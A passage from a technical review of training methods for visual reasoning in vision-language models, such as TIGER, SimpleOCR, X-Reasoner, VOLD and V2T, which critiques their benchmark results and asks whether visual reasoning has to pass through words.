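GRPO on images worked best for every model. SFT did worst on pictures. It lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on EMMA, which covers subjects such as physics and chemistry, from 30.6% to 24.1%. Self-distillation may carry the same risk, since copying text solutions can improve performance on printed problems while harming it on other images.

GRPO had an advantage in this comparison because it used far more computation. All the methods used the same problems, but GRPO passed through them 15 times, SFT three times and DPO once. GRPO also generated new solutions on each pass. Comparing GRPO on images with GRPO on text is fairer. On the benchmarks with pictures, training on text produced nearly half of the improvement, which suggests that much of TIGER's benefit comes from better general reasoning.

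For Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO raised accuracy on MATH-500 images from 70.9% to 82.4%, well above the original text score of 75.5%. The gap may not have closed, because the text score probably rose too. Training only on text versions of the same problems raised the image score to 79.3%. The main results compare trained models with the text scores of untrained ones, so they do not measure whether training reduced text skill.

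Qwen3-VL-8B solved 351 of the 500 problems before training and 407 after, but it transcribed 484 correctly both times, so better transcription does not explain the improvement. Longer answers do not explain it either, since average answer length fell for two of the four models and rose for the other two.

Lau and colleagues also tested whether TIGER's choice of problems matters. Training InternVL3.5-1B on random problems from the same source raised its average on three benchmarks by 3.2 points, compared with 6.3 for the selected problems. They conclude that targeting the gap is critical. Another explanation is that the selected problems are of useful difficulty. If a model has an even chance of solving a problem in either format, it will solve it as text and fail it as an image a quarter of the time, even without a gap. A model trained with GRPO learns a lot from such problems, while a random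 set includes many that the model always solves or always fails. Training on problems the model solves from images about half the time, regardless of its results on the text versions, would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Removing text in stages

Yao and colleagues used geometry problems with real diagrams. Training with full text had favoured text-centric accuracy, and removing the duplicated text had favoured vision-centric accuracy, so they tried two ways to get both benefits. Mixed training combines full-text and partial-text problems. A two-stage curriculum starts with full text, so that the model learns to reason about geometry, then switches to partial text, so that it has to read the diagram. Both methods use the same number of training steps.

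They also designed a loss that pulls the model's answers from partial text towards its answers from full text. The model first writes a correct solution from the full text. At each token $t$ of that solution, let $q_t$ be its next-token probabilities with the full text and $p_t$ its probabilities with the partial text. The loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

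where $T$ is the length of the solution and $w$ ranges over possible next tokens. Training treats $q_t$ as fixed, so the loss changes only the answers from partial text. Yao and colleagues add it to the reinforcement-learning objective with a weight of 0.01.

The distribution being trained comes first in this formula, which is usually called reverse KL. They call it a forward KL and write that it makes the partial-text answers cover whatever is likely with full text, but reverse KL behaves differently. Suppose that the model gives two good next words a probability of 50% each with full text, but gives one of them 100% with partial text. The loss is log 2 (about 0.69). If the two distributions were swapped, it would be infinite, because the other word has zero probability with partial text. The loss mainly discourages words that are unlikely with full text, and it allows the model to choose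 just one good continuation. That may be enough in mathematics, where a problem needs only one valid solution.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on PGPS9K (%) | PGPS9K, text-centric | PGPS9K, vision-centric | MathVerse, text-centric | MathVerse, vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.8 | 30.0 | 55.0 | 45.8 |
| Full text | 73.1 | 52.7 | 50.0 | 44.4 |
| Mixed | 70.1 | 65.7 | 54.9 | 48.3 |
| Curriculum | 70.6 | 66.3 | 57.0 | 50.6 |
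| Full text with KL loss | 73.3 | 54.3 | 57.0 | 48.8 |
| KL loss, then partial text | 73.4 | 67.9 | 53.8 | 48.6 |

Yao and colleagues recommend the KL loss followed by partial text. This combination gave the 7-billion-parameter model its best results on the problems it trained on, but did worse than the simple curriculum on MathVerse with both model sizes. For the 3-billion-parameter model, mixed training was best even on PGPS9K, with a vision-centric accuracy of 56.8%, compared with 55.3% for the combination and 54.0% for the curriculum.

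The combined method also improved the 7-billion-parameter model very little on MathVerse. The model's score rose 2.8 points on vision-centric problems and fell 1.3 on text-centric ones. Its overall score probably rose slightly, although the published averages show a fall from 51.1% to 50.6%. The untrained model's scores on the two groups imply an average of 49.5%, not 51.1%.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the weaker results come from differences in how the diagrams are marked. PGPS9K diagrams have symbols for parallel lines and equal lengths, while MathVerse diagrams often omit them, so a model may learn to read symbols in training that are missing in evaluation. Removing some of these symbols during training would test the idea.

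### Two tasks in one example

Wu and colleagues, who linked missed contradictions to an imbalance in attention, combine a text task and an image task in a single training prompt. It contains a text instruction, an image, a question about the image, and a request to respond to both the instruction and the question. The model learns to write the tasks' existing responses one after the other, so the method needs no new annotations.

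Their reasoning depends on the softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged. Suppose two image tokens have scores of 1 and 2, and two text tokens have scores of 6 and 7. When each pair appears alone, its weights are 27% and 73%, so training on the pairs separately cannot reveal an imbalance. When all four appear together, the image tokens receive less than 1% of the attention.

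This argument does not hold exactly for VLMs, because ordinary image examples already contain a written question, but the experiment gave the expected result. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on text and image tasks as separate examples barely changed the imbalance, while joining the same tasks reduced it by 34% and doubled the rate at which the model detected contradictions. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points on HardBLINK, a test of visual perception, by 2.4 and 4.4 points on two parts of the spatial benchmark SAT, and by 1.2 points on MMMU.

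Attention may not be the reason for these gains. The joined examples are also longer and require the model to keep track of two tasks, and comparing them with separate examples does not control for either difference. Adjusting attention directly had brought only small gains on visual benchmarks. These four scores do not measure performance on text-only tasks.

### Printing the question on the picture

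*SimpleOCR* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) moves the question into the image. It is printed below the picture in a random font, colour and size, and the text prompt only tells the model to answer the question in the image. Before training, moving the question lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by an average of 6.9 points over four benchmarks. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on 8,500 geometry and other mathematics and science problems in this format, and tested it with questions given as text, as usual.

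| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | Untrained | GRPO, question as text | GRPO, question in image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K (in training) | 37.6 | 44.3 | 43.4 |
| MMK12 (in training) | 53.6 | 61.9 | 62.3 |
| MathVerse | 43.9 | 46.4 | 47.7 |
| MathVision | 23.4 | 22.5 | 24.9 |
| MathVista | 64.2 | 66.9 | 68.7 |
| HallusionBench | 68.2 | 68.9 | 69.1 |
| ChartQA | 79.8 | 79.5 | 81.6 |

Peng and colleagues report relative improvements of 5.4% (2.7 percentage points) over the untrained model and 2.7% (1.4 points) over ordinary GRPO on the four unfamiliar benchmarks from MathVerse to HallusionBench. The gain over GRPO is the better measure of what printing the question adds. For the 3-billion-parameter model, that gain was 2.2 points.

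They attribute the benefit to removing a text shortcut, which forces the model to read the image, but one of their own tests casts doubt on this. When they printed every question in the same style, the average on MathVerse, MathVision and MathVista was 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.3% from ordinary GRPO. With random styles, it was 47.1%. A fixed style also removes the question from the text, so the variety of images may matter more than removing the shortcut.

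The advantage is also small compared with the effect of other settings. Changing the number of solutions per problem from six to three or nine lowered the average score on five unfamiliar benchmarks by more than a point. The researchers chose six because it gave the best results, and also used six for ordinary GRPO.

Training on an equal mix of the two formats gave an average of 49.3%, lower than training only on questions as text (50.3%) or only on questions in images (51.3%). Peng and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals, since one format rewards reading the text and the other rewards reading the image. But a hybrid method, in which the model generated half of its solutions to each problem from each format, did about as well as their main method. Its updates always used the ordinary format, so the conflict may depend on how training combines the two formats.

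### Pictures of text and other pictures

The largest improvements are on pictures of text. For each method, the next table uses the closest available comparison to separate the method's effect from the benefit of more training.

| Method | Compared with | Gain on pictures of text | Gain on other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation, Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K | Step-by-step prompt | 5.8 | not tested |
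| TIGER, four models | GRPO on text | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Curriculum, 3B and 7B | Full-text training | not tested | 0.5 and 6.2 on MathVerse |
| SimpleOCR, 3B and 7B | Ordinary GRPO | not tested | 2.2 and 1.4 |

TIGER provides the best evidence of transfer, because its training images contained no diagrams or photographs. Besides the four benchmarks above, Lau and colleagues tested it on complex charts (ChartQAPro), spatial questions about homes (RoboSpatial-Home), MMMU and the general benchmark MMStar. All four models improved on every one. The gains were 0.6 to 1.5 points on charts, 0.6 to 2.6 on spatial questions, and 1.6 on average over the four benchmarks. Gains this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison is with models that had no TIGER training, so some of the improvement may again come from better reasoning in general.

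TIGER's gains transferred less when it was applied to models that had already been through other reinforcement learning. Vision-SR1, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gained 18.8 points on MATH-500 images but only 0.5 on average over MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision and EMMA. Perception-R1, another version, gained 5.3 points on MATH-500 images and 0.9 on average over the other four benchmarks. Much of Vision-SR1's gain on MATH-500 images may be recovery of a skill lost in its earlier training, after which it scored 38.0% on MATH-500 text, compared with 63.8% for the original model.

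Even the gains on other pictures may partly reflect better reading of printed text. Charts and diagrams contain labels and numbers, and one version of each MathVerse problem prints the whole question in the image. Better reading could therefore have contributed to Qwen3-VL-8B's rise from 54.5% to 65.8% on MathVerse after TIGER, by far its largest gain on the benchmarks with pictures. The same model gained 1.4 points on RoboSpatial-Home, which depends less on printed text.

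### Harder problems

None of the five trials measures S2H generalisation, because none trains a model on easy images and tests it on harder images of the same kind. Moving from GSM8K to MMLU, or from PGPS9K to MathVerse, changes the subject or the style of the images as well as the difficulty.

TIGER comes closest to addressing the question, because it identifies problems that the model can solve in text but not as images. However, it then trains on images of those same problems, whereas Mix+ trained on HARD problems only in text and tested whether the skill transferred to images. MATH-500 would allow a similar test on a general-purpose model, since its problems are graded from level 1 to level 5. Researchers could apply TIGER to images of comparable problems from the lower levels, then test the model on images of level 5 problems. A matching run in text would show how well the reasoning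 itself generalises to harder problems.

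## Whether visual reasoning should go through words

After self-distillation or TIGER, a model still reasons in words, even when the problem is a picture. Some researchers think words are enough, so they strengthen a model's reasoning with text alone and expect the skill to carry over to images. Others argue that putting some visual problems into words loses important information, so they give the model new images, or vectors that stand in for images, as steps in its reasoning.

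### Training on text alone

*X-REASONER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further using only text. The first stage trained the model to imitate long solutions that the text model DeepSeek-R1 had written for 114,000 mathematics, science and coding questions. The second stage trained it on 57,000 written mathematics problems with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that TIGER uses.

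The resulting model, X-Reasoner, improved on visual benchmarks. But models can answer some benchmark questions without the image, so the gains could come from better guessing from the text. To check this, the researchers hid the images, ran the original model and X-Reasoner three times on each question, and removed the questions that the models consistently solved.

| Accuracy (%) | All questions, before | All questions, after | Remaining questions, before | Remaining questions, after |
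|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 53.0 | 56.4 | 39.3 | 41.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | 38.7 | 43.0 | 33.4 | 36.4 |
| MathVista | 62.8 | 69.0 | 57.9 | 60.6 |
| MathVision | 25.0 | 29.6 | 18.6 | 21.8 |

X-Reasoner's gains were smaller, but still present, after questions that did not require the image were removed. On MathVista, it answered 62 more of the 1,000 questions correctly than the original model. Only about 20 of those were among the 743 remaining questions, so roughly two thirds of the gain came from the removed questions. On MathVision, about 60% of the gain remained. These are rough estimates because the two sets of scores may come from different runs.

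The remaining gains are good evidence that reasoning learned from text can help with images, but they do not show that X-Reasoner reads images any better. It could extract the same facts from an image as before and make fewer mistakes when reasoning about them.

Longer answers do not fully explain the improvement either. Copying solutions increased the average answer length from 122 words to 946, while reinforcement learning alone increased it only to 232. Yet the two methods had almost the same scores on MMMU-Pro, 40.4% and 40.6%. Combining them raised the score to 42.5%.

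The benefit seems to depend on how much reasoning a question needs. Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, trained Gemma-3-12B on 260,000 written problems, mostly in Korean, and tested it on three Korean visual benchmarks. It improved notably on science problems and on questions that needed extended reasoning, but gained little or nothing on K-Viscuit, which tests factual knowledge. This makes sense, since practising mathematics does not teach a model to recognise an unfamiliar dish or building. However, the experiment covers one model, and the benchmarks also differ in answer format, with only K-Viscuit using multiple-choice questions.

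### Learning from a text-only teacher

X-Reasoner's teacher supplied solutions in advance and had no further role. Bousselham, Kuehne and Schmid (2025), in *VOLD*, kept the teacher involved during reinforcement learning. Their student was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and their teacher was Qwen3-8B, which cannot process images. Training used only text and had two stages:

1. The teacher writes solutions to a large set of problems, and the student learns to copy them.
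2. The student writes its own solutions to mathematics problems. GRPO rewards correct answers, and the teacher guides the student's wording wherever the answer is wrong.

For each solution, the loss in the second stage is

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \beta\,(1 - r)\sum_t D_t$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance, and $D_t$ is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token. A correct solution makes the last term zero, so the student can keep a successful method that differs from the teacher's.

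Bousselham and colleagues argue that this works only if the student already writes somewhat like the teacher, which they call alignment. The teacher has to predict the next token of a solution that the student began, and its predictions may be of little use if the student's style is very different. To test this, they replaced the teacher's solutions in the first stage with solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

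| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (%) | MathVision | LogicVista | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.9 | 40.3 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1's solutions, then GRPO | 24.4 | 41.1 | 55.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1's solutions, then GRPO with guidance | 24.5 | 41.2 | 55.1 |
| Teacher's solutions only | 18.6 | 28.9 | 49.7 |
| Teacher's solutions, then GRPO | 24.0 | 38.3 | 50.5 |
| Teacher's solutions, then GRPO with guidance (VOLD) | 28.0 | 45.0 | 55.2 |

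Guidance did not help when the student had first trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, but it helped considerably when the student had trained on the teacher's own solutions. Guidance still had no benefit after 500 steps of this training, and its benefit levelled off after about 3,000 steps.

Part of that benefit is regained accuracy, because copying the teacher's solutions, which the researchers had not checked for correctness, had lowered LogicVista accuracy by 11 points. A fairer measure of what VOLD adds is its lead over training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions followed by ordinary GRPO, which is close to X-Reasoner's recipe. That lead is 3.6 points on MathVision, 3.9 on LogicVista and zero on MMStar.

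MMStar's overall score also combines two opposite changes. VOLD raised accuracy on the reasoning questions from 53.5% to 55.9% but lowered it on the perception questions from 58.4% to 54.4%. Bousselham and colleagues found the same trade-off in VLAA-Thinker, a version of the same model trained on images, whose perception score fell to 53.2%. The loss therefore seems to come from training for long written reasoning rather than from leaving images out of the training.

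### Images and latent tokens as steps

A person solving a geometry problem may draw an extra line on the diagram. Several methods try to give models a similar aid. Some let the model call a program that crops or marks the image, and others have it generate a new picture. Still others use latent tokens, which are vectors the model produces or processes between the question and the answer. A latent token does not have to match anything in the model's vocabulary, so it could represent a shape that has no name.

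*Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) trains these tokens without specifying what they should represent:

1. Add a set of latent tokens to the model's input.
2. Prevent the question and answer tokens from attending to the image, so that only the latent tokens can.
3. Train the model to answer. All visual information now has to pass through the latent tokens, so training pushes them to hold whatever the answer requires.
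4. Restore normal attention, so that the answer can use both the image and the latent tokens.

*Machine Mental Imagery* (2025) first trains the model on both the words of a solution and latent tokens tied to visual representations. It then stops training the latent tokens directly and continues with the words.

A possible weakness of such methods is that the model still has the original image when it answers. It can therefore answer without using its latent tokens, and there is evidence that many models do. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) replaced the latent tokens in recent models with uninformative ones and found no change in accuracy. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) likewise concludes that the tokens act mostly as placeholders, and proposes describing in words what each intermediate image would have changed.

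These results are stronger evidence against current latent tokens than against latent visual reasoning in general. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* traces part of the problem to training data in which even perfect latent tokens would add little information beyond the original image. When the researchers trained models on a dataset where the tokens contained enough information to answer the question, the models did rely on them.

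Real intermediate images can cause a different problem. Yang, Naharas and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* that extra images increasingly interfere with written reasoning. They gave a model the first steps of a correct solution, with or without the accompanying images, and asked it to finish. On object counting, accuracy was 64% with the images and 56% without them when the model was given three steps, but 60% with and 66% without when it was given seven. Adding a grey border to the images lowered accuracy at every length. The differences are small, though, and every score is a multiple of 2%, which would fit a test of only 50 problems per condition.

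### Learning from images, then reasoning in words

Yang and colleagues' own method, V2T, uses intermediate images only during training. It starts from Zebra-CoT, a dataset of solutions in which pictures accompany the written steps. For example, a step in a visual-search problem may come with an enlarged view of part of the scene. The researchers removed problems that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could solve without the extra pictures and those that a much larger model could not solve even with them, which left about 23,000 examples.

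The method trains two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The teacher receives the problem, the written steps so far and their pictures, and learns to predict the next words. The student learns to write the same steps from the original image alone. Its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda \sum_t \text{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_t) + \beta L_{\text{attn}}$$

The first term rewards the student for predicting the correct written steps. The second pulls its next-token probabilities $p_t$ towards the teacher's, $q_t$, which are computed with the extra pictures. The third applies when an extra picture corresponds to a region of the original, as a crop does. It maps the teacher's attention within the crop onto the same region of the original image and trains the student to attend there.

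| Held-out Zebra-CoT problems (%) | Graph algorithms | Matrix puzzles | Tetris | Visual search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5 | 45.7 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 57.6 |
| Teacher | 48.5 | 65.8 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| V2T student | 61.5 | 81.9 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 75.5 |

Yang and colleagues report this as an average improvement of 14.3%, meaning percentage points over the teacher. This comparison puts the teacher at a disadvantage because it was trained to reason with extra pictures but tested without them, whereas the student was trained and tested under the same conditions. The gain over the untrained model is larger, at 17.9 points, but it includes the benefit of training on similar problems.

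Some of the held-out gains are also puzzling. According to the implementation details, the student trained only on visual-search problems. If the same student produced these scores, it improved most over the untrained model on matrix puzzles, by 36 points, even though it had not trained on them.

The results on a broader set of ten visual tests give a better idea of which parts of V2T matter, because they include a model trained on the written steps alone.

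| Model | Average over ten tests (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.8 |
| Written steps only | 56.2 |
| Teacher, without extra pictures | 54.9 |
| V2T without attention training | 57.1 |
| V2T | 61.8 |
| V2T followed by GRPO | 63.4 |

When the student was trained on written steps, also matching the teacher's word probabilities raised its score by only 0.9 points, leaving it still below the untrained model. Training its attention as well added another 4.7 points, so learning where to look in the original image helped most. The student's attention also overlapped more with the correct region in visual-search problems.

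The improvement is sensitive to the settings. The researchers tried four combinations of $\lambda$ and $\beta$, and the other three averaged 56.2% to 56.7%, again below the untrained model. They trained each combination only once, so the 61.8% could be partly due to chance or to choosing the best result.

V2T falls between the two approaches. The student writes only words and receives no new images, as in X-Reasoner, but its training signal comes partly from pictures, and the most useful part of that signal is not a description. The written steps can also be misleading about what the model does. In one example, the student correctly identifies a red traffic light after referring to a "zoomed-in view", although it never received or produced one. It kept the wording of the teacher's solutions while working from the original picture.

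Comparisons with other visual methods on the ten tests are less informative. Two models with latent tokens averaged 56.7% and 55.7%. Bagel-Zebra, which can generate pictures, averaged 57.8%, but the testing software supported only its text output, so the score does not measure reasoning with generated pictures. DeepEyes, which crops the image as it reasons, averaged 59.1%. On V\*Bench, a test of finding small details, DeepEyes scored 88.5% and V2T scored 80.1%, but DeepEyes had trained on data similar to that test.

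### Tasks that are hard to describe

If putting images into words is a serious obstacle, models should do badly on tasks that people solve mainly by looking. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 such questions, including following tangled lines, matching shadows and completing patterns. Adults averaged 94.1%, and the best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. On connecting lines, it scored 13.2%, compared with 89.5% for adults.

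Chen and colleagues described a "verbalization bottleneck" and made a second version of the test in which image and video generators answer by drawing on the picture. The generators showed promise at tracing lines and spotting small differences but were unreliable overall. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) also finds large gaps between people and models on 1,505 everyday visual questions, and little benefit from more reasoning at test time. These results are consistent with a limit on reasoning in words, but they would also occur if models misread the image before reasoning.

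Newer models do much better on some of these skills. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly. A model passed a question if at least one of its three attempts was right.

| Questions passed (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing lines | 28.0 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Mirror images | 50.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
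| Contours | 24.6 | 68.9 | 54.1 |
| Relative orientation | 23.1 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Reading text content | 16.8 | 45.3 | 42.3 |
| Counting | 10.7 | 27.5 | 22.9 |
| All questions | 37.2 | 65.6 | 63.9 |

How hard something is to describe does not predict the failures well. GPT-6 Astra passed far more questions on mirror images than on reading text, even though written text is the easiest visual content to put into words. In one example, four models made an error in reading rather than description when they took the misspelled word "cirto" in a speech bubble for "Grito", apparently because that word suited the picture.

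Comparing skills is risky because Su and colleagues removed questions that models found too easy, and may have removed more from some groups than from others. This screening also makes the scores lower than they would be on everyday images, while counting the best of three attempts makes them higher. GPT-6 Astra scored three times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on tracing lines, which suggests that a low score may not be a permanent limit of models that answer in words.

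### Length of the description and the chance to look again

A table can be described completely in fairly little text. For example, a few hundred tokens can reproduce a table with 12 rows and 12 columns, including all 144 values and the headings. The transcription controls on printed problems worked for the same reason.

Now suppose the question is whether one irregular shape is a rotated copy of another or its mirror image. The description "a blob with a bump on one side" fits both. If the shape has four straight sides, a short list of their lengths in clockwise order, such as 3, 5, 4, 7, can tell them apart. A rotated copy gives the same cycle from a different starting point, such as 4, 7, 3, 5. A mirror image gives the reverse, 7, 4, 5, 3, which doesn't match the original from any starting point.

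A curved outline has no obvious sides to list. A model could describe it adequately with the coordinates of 200 points, but it would then have to match the points on one outline to those on the other. Trying all 200 starting positions, with 200 points to compare each time, would take 40,000 comparisons, which is too many to write out in practice. A picture or a latent token might represent the outline more compactly, but the model would also need to rotate it accurately.

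How much a description must include also depends on the question. A partial description was almost enough for Park and colleagues' puzzles, but counting requires a full list of objects, which can be long even when each object is easy to describe. When Su and colleagues asked models how many rings in a picture matched the colour of a marked one, the correct answer was 106, and their totals ranged from 16 to 171.

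Mistakes in a table are also easier to repair. The image normally stays in the model's context while it writes, so the model can check a cell again if the value in, say, row 4, column 7 looks wrong. If two lists of coordinates fail to match, the shapes may differ or the model may have misplaced a point, and nothing in the lists indicates where to check. Generating a picture does not remove this problem, since a wrongly drawn outline can cause errors in every later step, but a crop is safer because it copies the original.

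Written reasoning can keep some connection to the image by including locations. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Visual-Thoughts*, trained Qwen2.5-VL both to reason in ordinary text and to give the coordinates of a box around each object it mentions. Ordinary text worked better for mathematics and boxes for questions about objects, so the researchers also trained the model to choose between them. For each training problem, the model writes half of its solutions in each style. The training then estimates the probability that a solution in one style would earn a higher reward than one in the other:

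$$P(\text{boxes better}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_b - \mu_t}{\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_t^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the rewards for boxes ($b$) and text ($t$), and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If three of four solutions are correct with boxes and one of four is correct in ordinary text, the estimate is about 0.79, and the model becomes more likely to choose boxes for similar problems. The 3-billion-parameter version matched the original 7-billion-parameter model on average over eight benchmarks. But a box around an irregular shape gives only its position and size, so this method would not help much with the rotation problem.
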